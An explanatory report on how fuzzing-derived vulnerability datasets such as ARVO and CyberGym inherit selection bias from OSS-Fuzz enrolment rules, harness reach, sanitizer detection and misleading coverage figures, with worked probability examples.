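# Harness reachability and open-source selection bias in vulnerability datasets built from fuzzing

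## How a fuzzer crash becomes an entry in a vulnerability dataset

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watching for faults. The idea dates from around 1990, when Miller and colleagues fed random strings to 88 programs and crashed over 24% of them, according to *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026). The largest fuzzing effort today is OSS-Fuzz, a free service through which Google has tested open-source projects since 2016. It uses continuous fuzzing, repeating the tests automatically, usually every day, as a project's code changes.

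Google runs OSS-Fuzz to get bugs fixed. Researchers also use its reports because each one includes an input that makes the faulty program fail, which ordinary vulnerability notices often lack. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo et al., 2026) rebuilt 6,138 vulnerabilities from these reports, and *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) turned 1,507 into test tasks for AI systems. A dataset built this way can contain only flaws that OSS-Fuzz found, and OSS-Fuzz finds some kinds of flaw far more easily than others.

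The front page of Google's *OSS-Fuzz* lists over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects as of May 2025. It is unclear whether the 50,000 include the 13,000. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately, which would make 63,000 faults in total. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) collected all 72,660 reports in the service's issue tracker, of which 56,173 had the status "Fixed". That number is between 50,000 and 63,000, so it doesn't resolve the question. The figure of 1,000 projects is too low, since Shirai and colleagues counted 1,288 in January 2025 and Kato and colleagues give 1,320 for August of that year.

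### Harness, feedback and sanitizer

A fuzzer produces strings of bytes. A software library is a set of functions that some other program has to call. The harness is a small program that joins the two by passing the fuzzer's bytes to chosen functions of the software under test. For an invented image library it could look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
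    Image *img = parse_image(data, size);
    if (img != NULL)
        free_image(img);
    return 0;
}
```

The first line has a standard form that most general-purpose fuzzers share. The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly, each time with a new array of bytes and its length. The second line passes the bytes to the parser, the part of the library that turns a file into a picture in memory, and the remaining lines clean up. Suppose the library can also write images to disk or fetch them over a network. This harness doesn't call those functions, either directly or through other functions, so the fuzzer can't find a flaw in them however long it runs. Code is reachable if some chain of calls leads to it from a harness, and covered once at least one fuzzing input has executed it.

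The form of the harness function already favours certain software. The manual for libFuzzer, the LLVM compiler project's fuzzer, recommends the tool for libraries with fairly small inputs that each take under 10 milliseconds to process, such as format parsers, compression and cryptography. The manual advises against using it on libraries that keep a lot of state between runs, start threads that outlive a single test, or need a file path instead of the bytes the fuzzer supplies. An image decoder fits easily, but a server that remembers who has logged in needs considerable work before a fuzzer can test it.

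From here on, "harness" always refers to the fuzzing program. In writing about AI, the word can also mean the software around a language model that gives it tools and memory, which this report calls a "scaffold". Usage also varies among fuzzing researchers. Görz and colleagues reserve "fuzz harness" for a project's whole collection of entry points and call each one a "fuzz target".

Purely random bytes rarely get past a parser's first few checks, so modern fuzzers use coverage feedback. LLVM's toy example is a function that crashes only when its input starts with "HI!". Random guessing would produce those three bytes about once in 16.8 million (256³) tries. libFuzzer records which parts of the code each input executes. When an input happens to start with "H", it passes the first check and reaches code that no earlier input had executed, so the fuzzer saves it to its corpus, the set of inputs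 it randomly alters. Further changes lead to "HI" and then to "HI!". In LLVM's sample run, the last progress line before the crash is for input 1,832.

Feedback helps a fuzzer less when a check rejects nearly correct inputs in the same way as all other incorrect ones. For example, every block in a PNG image file has a checksum, and almost any random change makes it wrong. LLVM suggests using a special build for fuzzing with such features turned off.

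A fuzzer can miss many memory errors because they cause no visible failure when they happen; the damage may surface during a later input or never. A sanitizer is code that the compiler adds to a program to check for errors such as memory misuse, and it stops the program with a report when it finds one. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* describes one of the sanitizers that OSS-Fuzz uses, which detects access beyond the end of a block of memory, use of memory that the program has already released, and a second release of the same memory. The manual's example program allocates an array of 100 integers, releases it and then reads one of its elements. An ordinary build would probably return some leftover value and exit without an error. With the sanitizer compiled in, the program stops at the faulty read and prints where in the code it read, released and allocated the memory. The checks roughly double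 the running time.

### One bug from crash to test task

Mei and colleagues trace an ImageMagick bug, number 42508698 in the OSS-Fuzz tracker. ImageMagick is a widely used open-source program for converting and editing images. A project must be enrolled in OSS-Fuzz before the service can find a crash in it. According to Google's *Architecture*, a maintainer or an outside volunteer writes one or more harnesses, OSS-Fuzz accepts the project, and the developer submits the files that specify how to build it. OSS-Fuzz then builds the project, once a day by default, and ClusterFuzz, the system that spreads the work over many machines, downloads the harnesses and runs them.

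In this case an input crashed ImageMagick at commit 6f6caf (a commit is a recorded change to the code). ClusterFuzz automatically files a report for such a crash and copies in the project's owners. According to Shirai and colleagues, the report gives the date, the project, the fuzzing engine, the harness and the type of crash. ClusterFuzz also narrows down which commit introduced the fault. It takes an older version that does not crash and a newer one that does, tests a version halfway between them, and keeps halving the interval until only a short range of commits remains.

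ImageMagick's maintainers committed a fix the next day. Since July 2026, a fix can start from a machine-written draft. Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would attach patches by CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent, to eligible reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. Google engineers would review each patch during the trial phase.

ClusterFuzz then runs the stored crash input on newer builds. Once the crash is gone, it marks the bug as fixed and closes the report, which becomes public at that point or 90 days after filing, whichever comes first. For the ImageMagick bug, the crash was gone at commit aa668b, which only edits the project's change log. OSS-Fuzz had tested a daily build, so the fix was among 14 commits that touched 83 files.

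The report can become a dataset entry only if OSS-Fuzz has labeled the crash as probably relevant to security, reproducible with the same input, and verified as fixed. Mei and colleagues then rebuild the old version with the matching versions of its dependencies, of which ImageMagick has 15. They keep the bug only if the stored input crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. They use the same input to search the 14 commits for the one that stopped the crash.

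An AI test task needs little more than this. In CyberGym's main setting, an AI agent receives the source code from just before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and must write its own crash input. Wang and colleagues count the attempt as a success if the input triggers a sanitizer in the version before the fix but not in the version after it. One task uses another image flaw, in which the function ReadMNGImage reads past the end of a buffer when a certain block of an MNG file is shorter than five bytes. An agent running GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function named in the description, found a sample MNG file among the project's tests and built a malformed version of it. The first attempt caused no crash, but after the agent added a single null byte, AddressSanitizer reported the error.

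The sanitizer determined which bugs OSS-Fuzz could record, and years later it also determines whether the AI system has passed.

### The chance that a flaw gets in

The target population of a study is the set of cases someone wants to apply its conclusion to. For a test of AI hacking ability, this could be the vulnerabilities in software that attackers exploit. Selection bias is error that arises when the way items enter a sample is related to what the study measures. For example, a poll taken at noon in a shopping street misses people with daytime jobs, and polling more shoppers there does not correct the bias.

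For fuzzing-derived datasets the way in is a series of steps, and a vulnerability has to pass all of them. Write $E$ for the event that its project is enrolled, $R$ that the faulty code is reachable from a harness, $T$ that some fuzzing input triggers the fault, $D$ that a crash or a sanitizer reveals it, and $K$ that the report survives later filtering. Then

$$P(\text{entry}) = P(E)\,P(R \mid E)\,P(T \mid E,R)\,P(D \mid E,R,T)\,P(K \mid E,R,T,D)$$

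Each factor is the probability of passing one step given that the vulnerability has passed all the earlier ones. By the chain rule of probability, the equation is exact even if the steps are not independent. A factor near zero keeps the product near zero. The factors also change with time, especially $T$. Kato and colleagues cite a measurement by Keller and colleagues that half of OSS-Fuzz bugs took more than 324 days from introduction to fix, although developers typically fixed them about two days after the fuzzer found them.

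This example uses two invented flaws and made-up numbers. The first flaw is a buffer overflow in a popular open-source image decoder that has had good harnesses for years. The second is in the login page of a home router, which lets in anyone who leaves the password empty. OSS-Fuzz does not accept closed-source projects, but we assume a 1 in 100 chance that the manufacturer took the login code from an enrolled open-source project.

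| Step | Image decoder | Router login page |
|---|---|---|
| Project enrolled | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Code reachable from a harness | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Fault triggered | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fault detected | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Report kept | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of entry | 0.1944 | 0.0000027 |

The decoder flaw is 72,000 times more likely to end up in the dataset than the login flaw. Yet the login flaw is easier to trigger, since an empty field is among the first inputs a fuzzer would produce. It is less likely to be recorded because hardly any harness would reach it, and because admitting the wrong person is not a memory error, so a sanitizer would not report it unless someone had written a special check into the harness.

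What this does to a test score depends on how the AI system fares on each kind of flaw. Let $p(v)$ be the chance that vulnerability $v$ enters the dataset and $s(v)$ the chance that the system solves it. In a large dataset the average score differs from the true average over the target population by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,s)}{\operatorname{E}[p]}$$

where the covariance in the numerator measures whether flaws that are likely to enter are also flaws that the system is likely to solve. Suppose the target population consists half of flaws like the decoder's and half of flaws like the router's, and the system solves 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second. Its true average is 40%. The dataset contains practically only decoder flaws and gives 60%. The size of the dataset appears nowhere in the expression, so ten times as many entries would leave the 20-point error where it is. With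 the two success rates swapped, the dataset would understate the system's ability by the same amount.

Part of the gap between the two flaws comes from the sanitizer, which adds its own bias because only faults that crash get recorded. Mei and colleagues name logic flaws among the classes that ARVO leaves out for this reason. Wang and colleagues restrict CyberGym to memory errors, mainly in C and C++ code, and defend the choice with reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which such errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable defence for the detection step, at least for the kind of software those companies write, but it does not address the earlier steps. If the router's flaw were a buffer overflow in the same login code, with the decoder's 0.9 for detection, its chance of entry would rise to 0.000243, still 800 times lower than the decoder's.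 Enrolment and reach account for all of that remaining difference, and they are the main subject of what follows.

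## Which projects are enrolled in continuous fuzzing

OSS-Fuzz had 47 projects in May 2017, when SecurityWeek reported that Google would pay projects to join. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) uses bug reports from 316 projects up to October 2020. Google (2023) reported 850 projects in February 2023, and there were 1,311 by September 2025 (Shirai, Nourry et al., 2026, *Does Programming Language Matter?*). These projects are still a very small part of all open-source software, and Google's admission rules make them atypical.

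### How a project gets in

To be accepted into OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, an open-source project must have "a significant user base" or be critical to global IT infrastructure, according to Google's *Accepting New Projects*. Google considers each request individually. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says it looks at how exposed the software is to remote attacks (for example, a library that processes untrusted input) and how many users or other projects depend on it. Google hopes to relax the requirement in future.

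To apply, someone proposes adding a short file to OSS-Fuzz's code repository. The file gives the project's homepage, the address of its source code, its main programming language and an email address for bug reports. The email address must belong to an established committer, meaning someone whose changes already appear in the project's history, and that person needs a Google account to see everything OSS-Fuzz finds. Google (2019) announced that it would also email critical projects directly, without waiting for them to apply.

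After acceptance, the applicant supplies two more files, described in Google's *Setting up a new project*. The Dockerfile defines a container, an isolated Linux environment with the tools and libraries the project needs, and `build.sh` compiles the project and its harnesses in that container. People still write most harnesses by hand, according to Görz and colleagues.

Google would like maintainers to keep the harnesses in their own repository and test them along with everything else. If the maintainers aren't interested, an outsider can write the harnesses and Google will store them, as Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz* explains. Its examples are libxml2 and expat, which parse XML files, and c-ares, which looks up internet addresses. The same page warns that such harnesses may quickly stop working because nobody tests them when the project changes, and that Google may be unable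 to notify outsiders of the security bugs they helped to find. An important library can therefore be enrolled without much help from its maintainers, as long as someone else is willing to do the work.

The work also continues after enrolment. The Python code checker Pylint parses programs with a library called astroid. According to Pylint's *OSS-Fuzz integration*, contributors may have to edit the build files and make a new container image whenever astroid's dependencies change or someone adds a harness.

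### What the technical rules favour

A company can't enrol closed-source software in OSS-Fuzz, but it can run ClusterFuzz, which is open source, on its own machines. Crashes found this way don't go into the public tracker.

The container requirement favours software that compiles unattended on Linux, as most Linux libraries already do. A program that builds only on Windows, or that needs a particular device attached, would have to change first. OSS-Fuzz runs the compiled code on x86_64 processors, the standard kind in PCs and servers, and optionally on their 32-bit predecessor, i386. It doesn't offer ARM, the processor family in nearly all phones, so it never runs ARM-specific code. Google points out that fuzzing on i386 can uncover bugs that also affect 32-bit ARM devices, which is true for code that both processors share.

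The supported languages are C, C++, Go, Rust, Python, Swift, JavaScript, and Java with its relatives such as Kotlin. PHP, which many websites are written in, is missing, and this affects which types of flaw can appear. Shirai and colleagues cite a dataset of published vulnerabilities by Nikitopoulos and colleagues, in which memory-bounds errors were the most common category in C files and cross-site scripting was the most common in PHP files. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker plant code in a web page that then runs in other visitors' browsers. The language list excludes PHP applications with such flaws, whether or not a sanitizer could detect them.

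A harness must also do all its work inside a single process, so it can't start a server in the background and send it messages. Google reports any input that takes more than about 25 seconds or 2.5 GB of memory as a bug, and recommends small harnesses that each test one component. These limits, like libFuzzer's requirements, suit parsers and similar libraries. Software that needs a database, a second computer or a user clicking through menus doesn't meet them unless a developer separates out a part that does.

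OSS-Fuzz requires a contact who is an established committer, which favours active projects. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that finding more vulnerabilities increases the burden on maintainers, who must look after the harnesses and write the fixes, so a volunteer with little time has a reason not to enrol. Google's machine-written patches reduce this work, but so far only for memory errors in C and C++, so they make enrolment most attractive to the kind of project that is already most common in OSS-Fuzz. Neglected projects plausibly contain more old flaws than active ones. If so, the contact requirement excludes some of the software that is easiest to attack.

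### What Google pays for

Google introduced rewards for integrating projects into OSS-Fuzz in 2017. Projects qualified if they had a large user base or a critical role in global infrastructure, which is nearly the same test as for admission. By February 2023 Google had paid over $600,000 to more than 65 people for integrating new projects, and it raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $30,000 per project.

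Under Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules*, a first integration earns up to $5,000 if the harnesses are in the project's own repository and build system. The rules give a criticality score of at least 0.7 as an example of what makes a project important enough. This score is an automated estimate, from 0 to 1, of a project's influence and importance. An "ideal" integration earns up to $15,000. Contributors can earn up to $1,000 for each 10% increase in line coverage, the share of lines that fuzzing executes, up to a total of $5,000. A further $5,000 is available for improving the results of Fuzz Introspector, a tool that shows which code the harnesses don't reach. Görz and colleagues summarise the coverage conditions as either exceeding 50% or gaining at least 10%.

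Paying by percentage of coverage favours small projects. In the sample that Shirai and colleagues studied, the median Python project had 25,602 lines of code and the median C project had 199,011. If coverage refers to the whole project, earning the same $1,000 takes about 2,600 newly covered lines in the Python project and about 19,900 in the C project. The payment doesn't depend on whether an attacker could exploit those lines. Google separately offers rewards of up to $11,337 for finding a critical vulnerability with widespread impact and for adding a new sanitizer that finds at least two real vulnerabilities. The sanitizer reward could bring new types of flaw into the datasets.

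It is unclear how much rewards have affected enrolment. By early 2023, 850 projects had enrolled and just over 65 contributors had been paid, so most projects probably joined without a reward, unless a few people each integrated a great many.

### Enrolled and unenrolled software

The Open Source Security Foundation's Scorecard automatically grades the security practices of open-source projects, partly by checking whether they are on OSS-Fuzz's list. In *OpenSSF Scorecard*, Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022) collected the results in May 2022 for packages in npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python. The check found 50 of 832,422 npm packages (about 1 in 16,600) and 104 of 191,483 PyPI packages (about 1 in 1,800) on the list.

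These ratios exaggerate the gap, because anyone can publish a package, and a large share of those in both registries are tiny or abandoned and would fail any sensible admission rule. The npm figure also predates JavaScript support, which Google still described as coming soon in February 2023. But fuzzing is uncommon even where the language makes it easy. Go has fuzzing built into its standard tools, yet Nourry and colleagues, cited by Shirai and colleagues, examined 11,341 Go projects and found that only 3.15% of test functions used it.

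A Linux distribution such as Ubuntu makes a better comparison, because its maintainers have already picked out software that people install. In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) started from about 75,799 Ubuntu packages and obtained 5,467 programs that they could fuzz. They ran two standard fuzzers, AFL++ and Honggfuzz, for three days each on one 30-core machine and found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs, about one program in eight. Each fuzzer had only 2,160 core-hours in total, an average of 24 minutes per program.

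Some of the 675 programs may belong to projects that OSS-Fuzz also tests, so the result can't be treated as a measurement of unenrolled software alone. It shows how many bugs a brief search can still find across a distribution. Nikolić and Jain argue that intensive fuzzing of a small set of important programs makes those programs safer but leaves even trivial bugs in all the others. If they are right, an AI system could find new vulnerabilities more easily in an ordinary Ubuntu package than in an enrolled library whose shallow bugs OSS-Fuzz helped remove years ago. A test made of old OSS-Fuzz bugs wouldn't reveal this difference, because it gives the system the library as it was before each bug was fixed.

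Neither study set out to compare enrolled projects with similar unenrolled ones. A proper comparison would require matching projects by language, size, age and number of users, then searching both groups for flaws with a method other than fuzzing. Without one, researchers can identify which software is missing from OSS-Fuzz, but it is much harder to determine how its flaws differ from those in enrolled projects.

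### The software that dominates

In Shirai and colleagues' data, only 563 of the 1,311 enrolled projects had at least ten bugs. They think a project with almost no bugs after a long period of fuzzing probably has a faulty configuration or ineffective harnesses, since a complete absence of bugs is improbable. Some of the projects with few bugs had also joined only recently. They grouped 559 of the 563 projects by main language, leaving out Swift and JavaScript, which had two projects each. The last column is the number of reports per project.

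| Language | Projects | Bug reports | Reports per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 264 | 47,128 | 179 |
| C | 78 | 5,364 | 69 |
| Go | 74 | 3,180 | 43 |
| Java | 67 | 2,339 | 35 |
| Python | 41 | 769 | 19 |
| Rust | 35 | 2,664 | 76 |

C and C++ together account for 61% of these projects and 85% of the reports. The 559 projects produced 61,444 of the 63,652 closed reports that Shirai and colleagues started with, and all the others produced only about 2,200, or 3.5%. A dataset could therefore be accurately described as drawing on a service with over 1,300 projects even if nearly all its material came from fewer than half of them.

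The distribution within that half is also uneven. The media converter FFmpeg alone had over 400 reported bugs by September 2024, according to *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024). That paper gives an average of 22 bugs per project, which is hard to reconcile with its total of just over 12,000 bugs in more than 1,250 projects. A project's programming language also affects how many of its reports concern security. The table shows more reports per project for Rust than for C, but fewer than 10% of the Rust bugs are vulnerabilities, so Rust adds less to a vulnerability dataset than a reader might expect from the table.

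The examples in Google's integration guide give a rough idea of the kinds of software enrolled. They include three cryptography libraries (BoringSSL, OpenSSL and s2n), two libraries for matching text patterns (re2 and PCRE2), two for fonts and text layout (FreeType and HarfBuzz), the SQLite database and FFmpeg. Nearly all the examples are libraries that other programs call, and most of them turn a block of bytes into something else. Google picked these as good examples, so they probably look tidier than the full list, which also includes much larger systems such as the container manager Kubernetes and the machine-learning framework TensorFlow.

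### Libraries as stand-ins for the products that use them

Google has a good reason to prefer such libraries. When it launched OSS-Fuzz, it argued that weaknesses in the open-source foundation "impact all who build on it", as quoted by SecurityWeek. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, let attackers read past the end of a buffer, which put the private keys of servers using the library at risk. Manufacturers of closed-source products embed the same code. OSS-Fuzz has a setting that lets companies whose products use an enrolled project receive its bug reports as soon as they are filed, if the maintainers approve.

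How far this justifies treating libraries as representative depends on how one counts vulnerabilities. Suppose that 1,000 products all contain a library with one flaw, and that each product also has one flaw in its own code. There are 1,001 distinct flaws, only one of which is in the library. But if we count the flaws an attacker could exploit in each product, there are 2,000, and half come from the library. By the second count, a dataset that favours popular libraries is closer to their real share than a random sample of distinct flaws, which would include very few library flaws.

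The second count still leaves out the code that each manufacturer wrote for its own product. It also assumes that every product exposes the library's flaw, but a manufacturer may have switched off the affected feature, or the product may never pass untrusted data to it. On the other hand, manufacturers may keep shipping an old version long after the library's developers have fixed the flaw, so the flaw can still matter well after the fix date recorded in OSS-Fuzz.

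OSS-Fuzz can also find bugs in libraries that aren't enrolled. When an enrolled program calls such a library, a harness for the program may crash in the library's code. Google asks the program's developers to add the library's maintainers to the report. Whether fuzzing finds a library's bugs this way depends on which of its functions the harness reaches.

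## What code a harness can reach, and how coverage reports measure it

Suppose the image library in the earlier code example has 10,000 lines and a single harness, which passes the fuzzer's bytes to `parse_image`. That function and everything it calls form a 3,000-line decoder. After a year of fuzzing, inputs have executed 2,400 of those lines. OSS-Fuzz's coverage report would show 80% coverage, because it divides by the 3,000 lines that the harness pulls in. Those 2,400 lines are 24% of the whole library.

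The table divides the library's code into five sets, each of which lies inside the one above it.

| Set | Lines | What drops out before the next set |
|---|---|---|
| All code in the project | 10,000 | Windows-only code and a feature that the build switches off |
| Compiled into the fuzzing build | 9,000 | Encoders and download functions that the harness doesn't call |
| Reachable from the harness | 3,000 | Code behind checks that no input has passed |
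| Covered | 2,400 | Lines that have run only with harmless values |
| Executed with the values or state that trigger the flaw | Depends on the flaw | |

With one flaw per 1,000 lines, the library has ten flaws. On average, 2.4 of them lie in code that the fuzzer has executed, 0.6 in decoder code that it hasn't, and seven outside the harness's reach. Longer fuzzing could at most add the 0.6 to the flaws in executed code. It may not find all of the 2.4 either, because a faulty line can run many times without failing. If the fuzzer ever supplies the triggering values for half of the flaws in executed code, it triggers 1.2 of the ten on average. In the formula for a flaw's chance of entering a dataset, $P(R \mid E)$ is then 0.3 and $P(T \mid E,R)$ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

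The calculation assumes that flaws are spread evenly through the code, which isn't true of real libraries. Decoders process complicated, untrusted files and may well contain more flaws per line than the rest of a library. If so, a harness for the decoder reaches a larger share of the library's flaws than of its lines.

### What the build omits and what harnesses don't call

The compiler processes only the files and features that the build script selects. A Linux build leaves out Windows code and any optional features that the script switches off. A build can also lack a whole dependency. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, which came with Ubuntu's document viewers by default but wasn't part of the relevant OSS-Fuzz build.

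In the invented library, the largest loss comes at the next step, because the harness calls only the decoder. A real example is casync, a file synchronisation tool. According to pwn.college's *All Projects*, a set of notes on OSS-Fuzz projects, casync's only harness compresses and decompresses a stream of random data and executes 10% of the project's code. The harness skips several compression options, such as XZ, and all of the utility functions.

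Better harnesses can reach a lot of this code. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes and refines harnesses for libraries. On 20 libraries, its harnesses executed 179,619 branches (the ways execution can continue after a condition), 45.1% more than OSS-Fuzz's harnesses did. This implies that OSS-Fuzz's harnesses executed about 123,800 branches and missed at least 55,800 that some input could have executed.

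Calling a function does not necessarily run all the code it can reach, however. With five harnesses per library, FuzzAgent covered 59% of the functions that the libraries offer to other programs, but only 41% of all branches.

### Reachable code that no input executes

A "fuzz blocker" is anything that stops a fuzzer from exploring part of the code. Gao and colleagues, cited by Shirai and colleagues, sorted fuzz blockers into five categories and attributed 61.7% of them to the design of the harness. More computing time wouldn't remove these blockers, but rewriting the harness could.

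Some code runs only in circumstances that a fuzzer's input doesn't control. For example, a program may have code to handle running out of memory, a missing file or a dropped network connection. These failures rarely happen during tests on Google's machines, so the code rarely runs, however the fuzzer changes its input. GitHub recommends fault injection, in which the tester deliberately causes such failures.

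Processor-specific code causes a similar problem. Görz and colleagues found that coverage of Apache Arrow, a data-processing library, dropped after its developers added several versions of the same routines for different processors. The program picks a version to match the processor it is running on, so the fuzzer never executes the others.

A dependency can also be in the build but lack instrumentation, the counters a compiler adds to record which code each input executes. Without these counters, the fuzzer would have to produce all three bytes of LLVM's "HI!" example at once by chance. Dowad says such an unguided fuzzer can be orders of magnitude less likely to find obscure bugs. GitHub infers from low coverage figures that several libraries used by the PDF reader Poppler lacked instrumentation.

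### How Fuzz Introspector compares reach with execution

OSS-Fuzz measures coverage separately from fuzzing. The general procedure, described in SRLabs' *coverage analysis*, is to recompile the software with coverage counters, replay the fuzzer's saved inputs, and merge the results into a report. A developer then uses the report to work out whether each gap is unreachable code, or needs a better starting input or another harness.

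Besides line coverage, OSS-Fuzz's reports can include function coverage, which is the share of functions called when the program runs on the inputs, and region coverage. Region coverage divides the code at the points where execution can take different paths, so it resembles branch coverage. Shirai and colleagues reproduce a report for Avahi, which lets devices on a local network find each other, that shows coverage of 76.66% of lines, 72.40% of functions and 79.21% of regions.

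None of these shows whether an unexecuted function was within the harness's reach, a gap that Fuzz Introspector is meant to fill. According to OpenSSF, the foundation behind the Scorecard, the tool lists every function with its coverage, reachability and complexity, and draws a call tree for each harness. It builds the tree by reading the code without running it, starting with the functions the harness calls, then the functions those call, and so on. It then colours each call by how often it ran during the coverage measurement: red for never, yellow for a few times and green for many.

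A long red stretch points to a blocker. Fuzz Introspector's *Identify and analyse fuzz blocker* works through a report on htslib, whose call tree has large red gaps beginning at around positions 1100, 2100 and 4000. The tool ranks the conditions responsible by the complexity of the code behind them. Behind the second in the ranking lies code that runs only if htslib has opened a file for writing:

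```c
fd->mode == 'w'
```

The harness always opens its file for reading, so the condition is always false. The call tree includes the writing code because a chain of calls leads to it, but no input to this harness can execute it. Static reachability, which is worked out from the source code alone, therefore overestimates how much code this harness can execute.

It can also be too strict. Suppose the invented image library supports several formats and chooses the decoder like this:

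```c
const struct format *fmt = find_format(data, size);
return fmt->decode(data, size);
```

Here `decode` is a function pointer, a variable that holds the location of a function. The program sets it at run time, after reading the first bytes of the file, so the source line alone doesn't determine whether the call leads to the PNG or the JPEG decoder. A call-graph tool that records no call at this point will miss every decoder, while one that assumes a call to any function of the right type will include functions the program never uses there. Plugins are even harder to analyse, because the program loads them from separate files at run time and their code may not be in the build that the tool analysed. Shirai and colleagues cite work by Liyanage and colleagues, who found that static methods both overestimate and underestimate the amount of reachable code.

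Reachability analysis can greatly underestimate how many functions a harness can reach. A report generated by Fuzz Introspector (2026) for code that handles debugging data counts 49 covered functions but only eight reachable ones. Two of the eight hadn't run, so 43 of the covered functions were missing from the tool's list of reachable functions. The tool therefore reports that 75% of reachable functions were covered (six of eight). Since any function that ran was reachable, there were at least 51 reachable functions, and 96% of those 51 were covered. The report includes a warning that its reachability analysis is an approximation.

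### The denominator problem

A compiler normally deletes functions that nothing in the finished program calls (dead-code elimination). Görz and colleagues explain that the total in an OSS-Fuzz coverage report is the number of distinct lines left after this step across all the project's harnesses. Code that no harness uses can therefore be missing from the total, and the coverage percentage can overstate how much of the project fuzzing has tested. Guetzli, a JPEG encoder, has a reported coverage of 80%, but pwn.college notes that the project's only harness leaves out a large piece of functionality.

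The same rule can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a developer adds a second harness to the invented library, for its 4,000-line encoder, and the fuzzer executes 1,000 of those lines:

| | First harness only | Both harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines executed | 2,400 | 3,400 |
| Lines in the report | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Reported coverage | 80% | 49% |
| Share of the whole library | 24% | 34% |

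The executed code now contains one more flaw on average, but reported coverage has dropped by 31 percentage points. Görz and colleagues found 23 real cases in which coverage fell because the build again included code that the compiler had previously deleted. Google pays a reward for each 10% increase in line coverage, but it would pay nothing for the second harness if it takes the percentage directly from such a report.

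Outside code can distort the figure downward. The project grpc-httpjson-transcoding has only 255 lines of its own. In late 2021 its coverage report began to include two libraries totaling 42,000 lines, and reported coverage fell by 93%. In a late 2022 report on the download tool curl, the fuzzer had executed 50.64% of curl's own 45,132 lines and 7.26% of the 108,526 lines in the encryption library OpenSSL. With three smaller parts included, total coverage was 23.21%.

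Whether outside code belongs in the coverage figure is debatable. Görz and colleagues leave it out when judging how well a project tests its own code, but they note that another project's harnesses may not use a library the way this project does. OpenSSL's lines matter for predicting which flaws could enter a dataset, since a crash there can also produce a report. Separate figures for each part, as in the curl report, are more useful than a single percentage.

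Comparisons between programs, or even between versions of one program, have the same problem. *OverrideFuzz* (2026) tests language interpreters by generating scripts for them to run. Its coverage percentages for CPython, the standard Python interpreter, were low partly because the CPython build includes networking and other modules that these scripts can't reach. The paper also warns against comparing percentages from different CPython versions, because the number of lines counted differs between them.

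### Errors in the count of covered lines

The numerator of a coverage figure can also mislead, because it includes code that runs whenever the harness starts, whatever the fuzzer supplies. The Bitcoin Core developer dergoegge (2024), in *fuzz*, proposed resetting the coverage counters after this start-up code runs, so that the project's reports would show only what fuzzing had reached.

The starting inputs can also inflate the count. Developers often give the fuzzer a set of valid files, and a report replays these along with everything the fuzzer has saved. Görz and colleagues describe a hypothetical project whose starting files cover 80% of the code but whose format has an integrity check. The program rejects every altered file, so none of the fuzzer's own inputs get past the check. The report still shows 80%, even though the fuzzer has tested that code only with the developers' original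 files.

Reported coverage can also be too low. In 158 of their case studies, Görz and colleagues found that the saved set of inputs had shrunk drastically or was very small to begin with. For a harness of the administration tool sudo, the set fell from about 12,000 inputs to 21 at the start of 2023. They traced the problem to coverage runs that exceeded a memory or time limit but that OSS-Fuzz recorded as successful. They have since helped the OSS-Fuzz team fix this, but older reports still contain the errors.

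### Why covered code can still hide a flaw

GitHub's article includes a small web-server function that divides the length of a request's content by

```c
FRAME_SIZE * 2 - r.padding
```

`FRAME_SIZE` is 2,156, and the client chooses `r.padding`. If the client chooses 4,312, the server divides by zero and crashes. In GitHub's test, the function ran 1,910 times without a crash, and a coverage report would have shown 100% line coverage for it.

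If the padding were a random 32-bit number, the chance of hitting 4,312 at least once in 1,910 runs would be about 1 in 2.2 million. Real fuzzers don't choose numbers that evenly, but ordinary coverage feedback wouldn't help them here. The "HI!" program has intermediate steps that coverage feedback can detect, but a padding of 4,311 executes exactly the same code as a padding of 7, so the fuzzer wouldn't save 4,311 and continue from there.

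Value coverage restores these intermediate steps. The tester divides a variable's possible values into ranges and makes the fuzzer treat each range as a separate piece of code. An input whose padding falls in a new range then counts as progress, and the fuzzer saves it. If the ranges around 4,312 are narrow enough, the fuzzer has a good chance of hitting that exact number. LLVM's compiler and libFuzzer can record the values used in divisions, which would work here. AFL++'s CmpLog feature would not, because it records values in comparisons and this function has none. Tracking every variable would create far too many cases, so GitHub advises choosing variables that the input controls and that are used in risky operations. The tester therefore has to suspect roughly where the flaw is.

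Other flaws depend on the order of events. For example, a program might read a list of commands, including one that draws a picture and one that frees the picture's memory. Drawing and then freeing is harmless, but freeing and then drawing uses memory the program no longer holds. Standard fuzzers record edges, which are the steps from one block of code to the next. Both orders follow the same edges because the program returns to its command loop after each command. Once a fuzzer has tried the harmless order, the dangerous order adds no new edges.

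Context-sensitive coverage records each edge and what ran before it. AFL++ can combine an edge with the chain of function calls that led to it, or with a chosen number of previous locations. This produces many more combinations, most of which a program won't execute. The article, drawing on one researcher's experience, sets a target of more than 90% for edge coverage and counts anything above 60% as very good for context-sensitive coverage. These are rules of thumb, and the projects behind them aren't a random sample.

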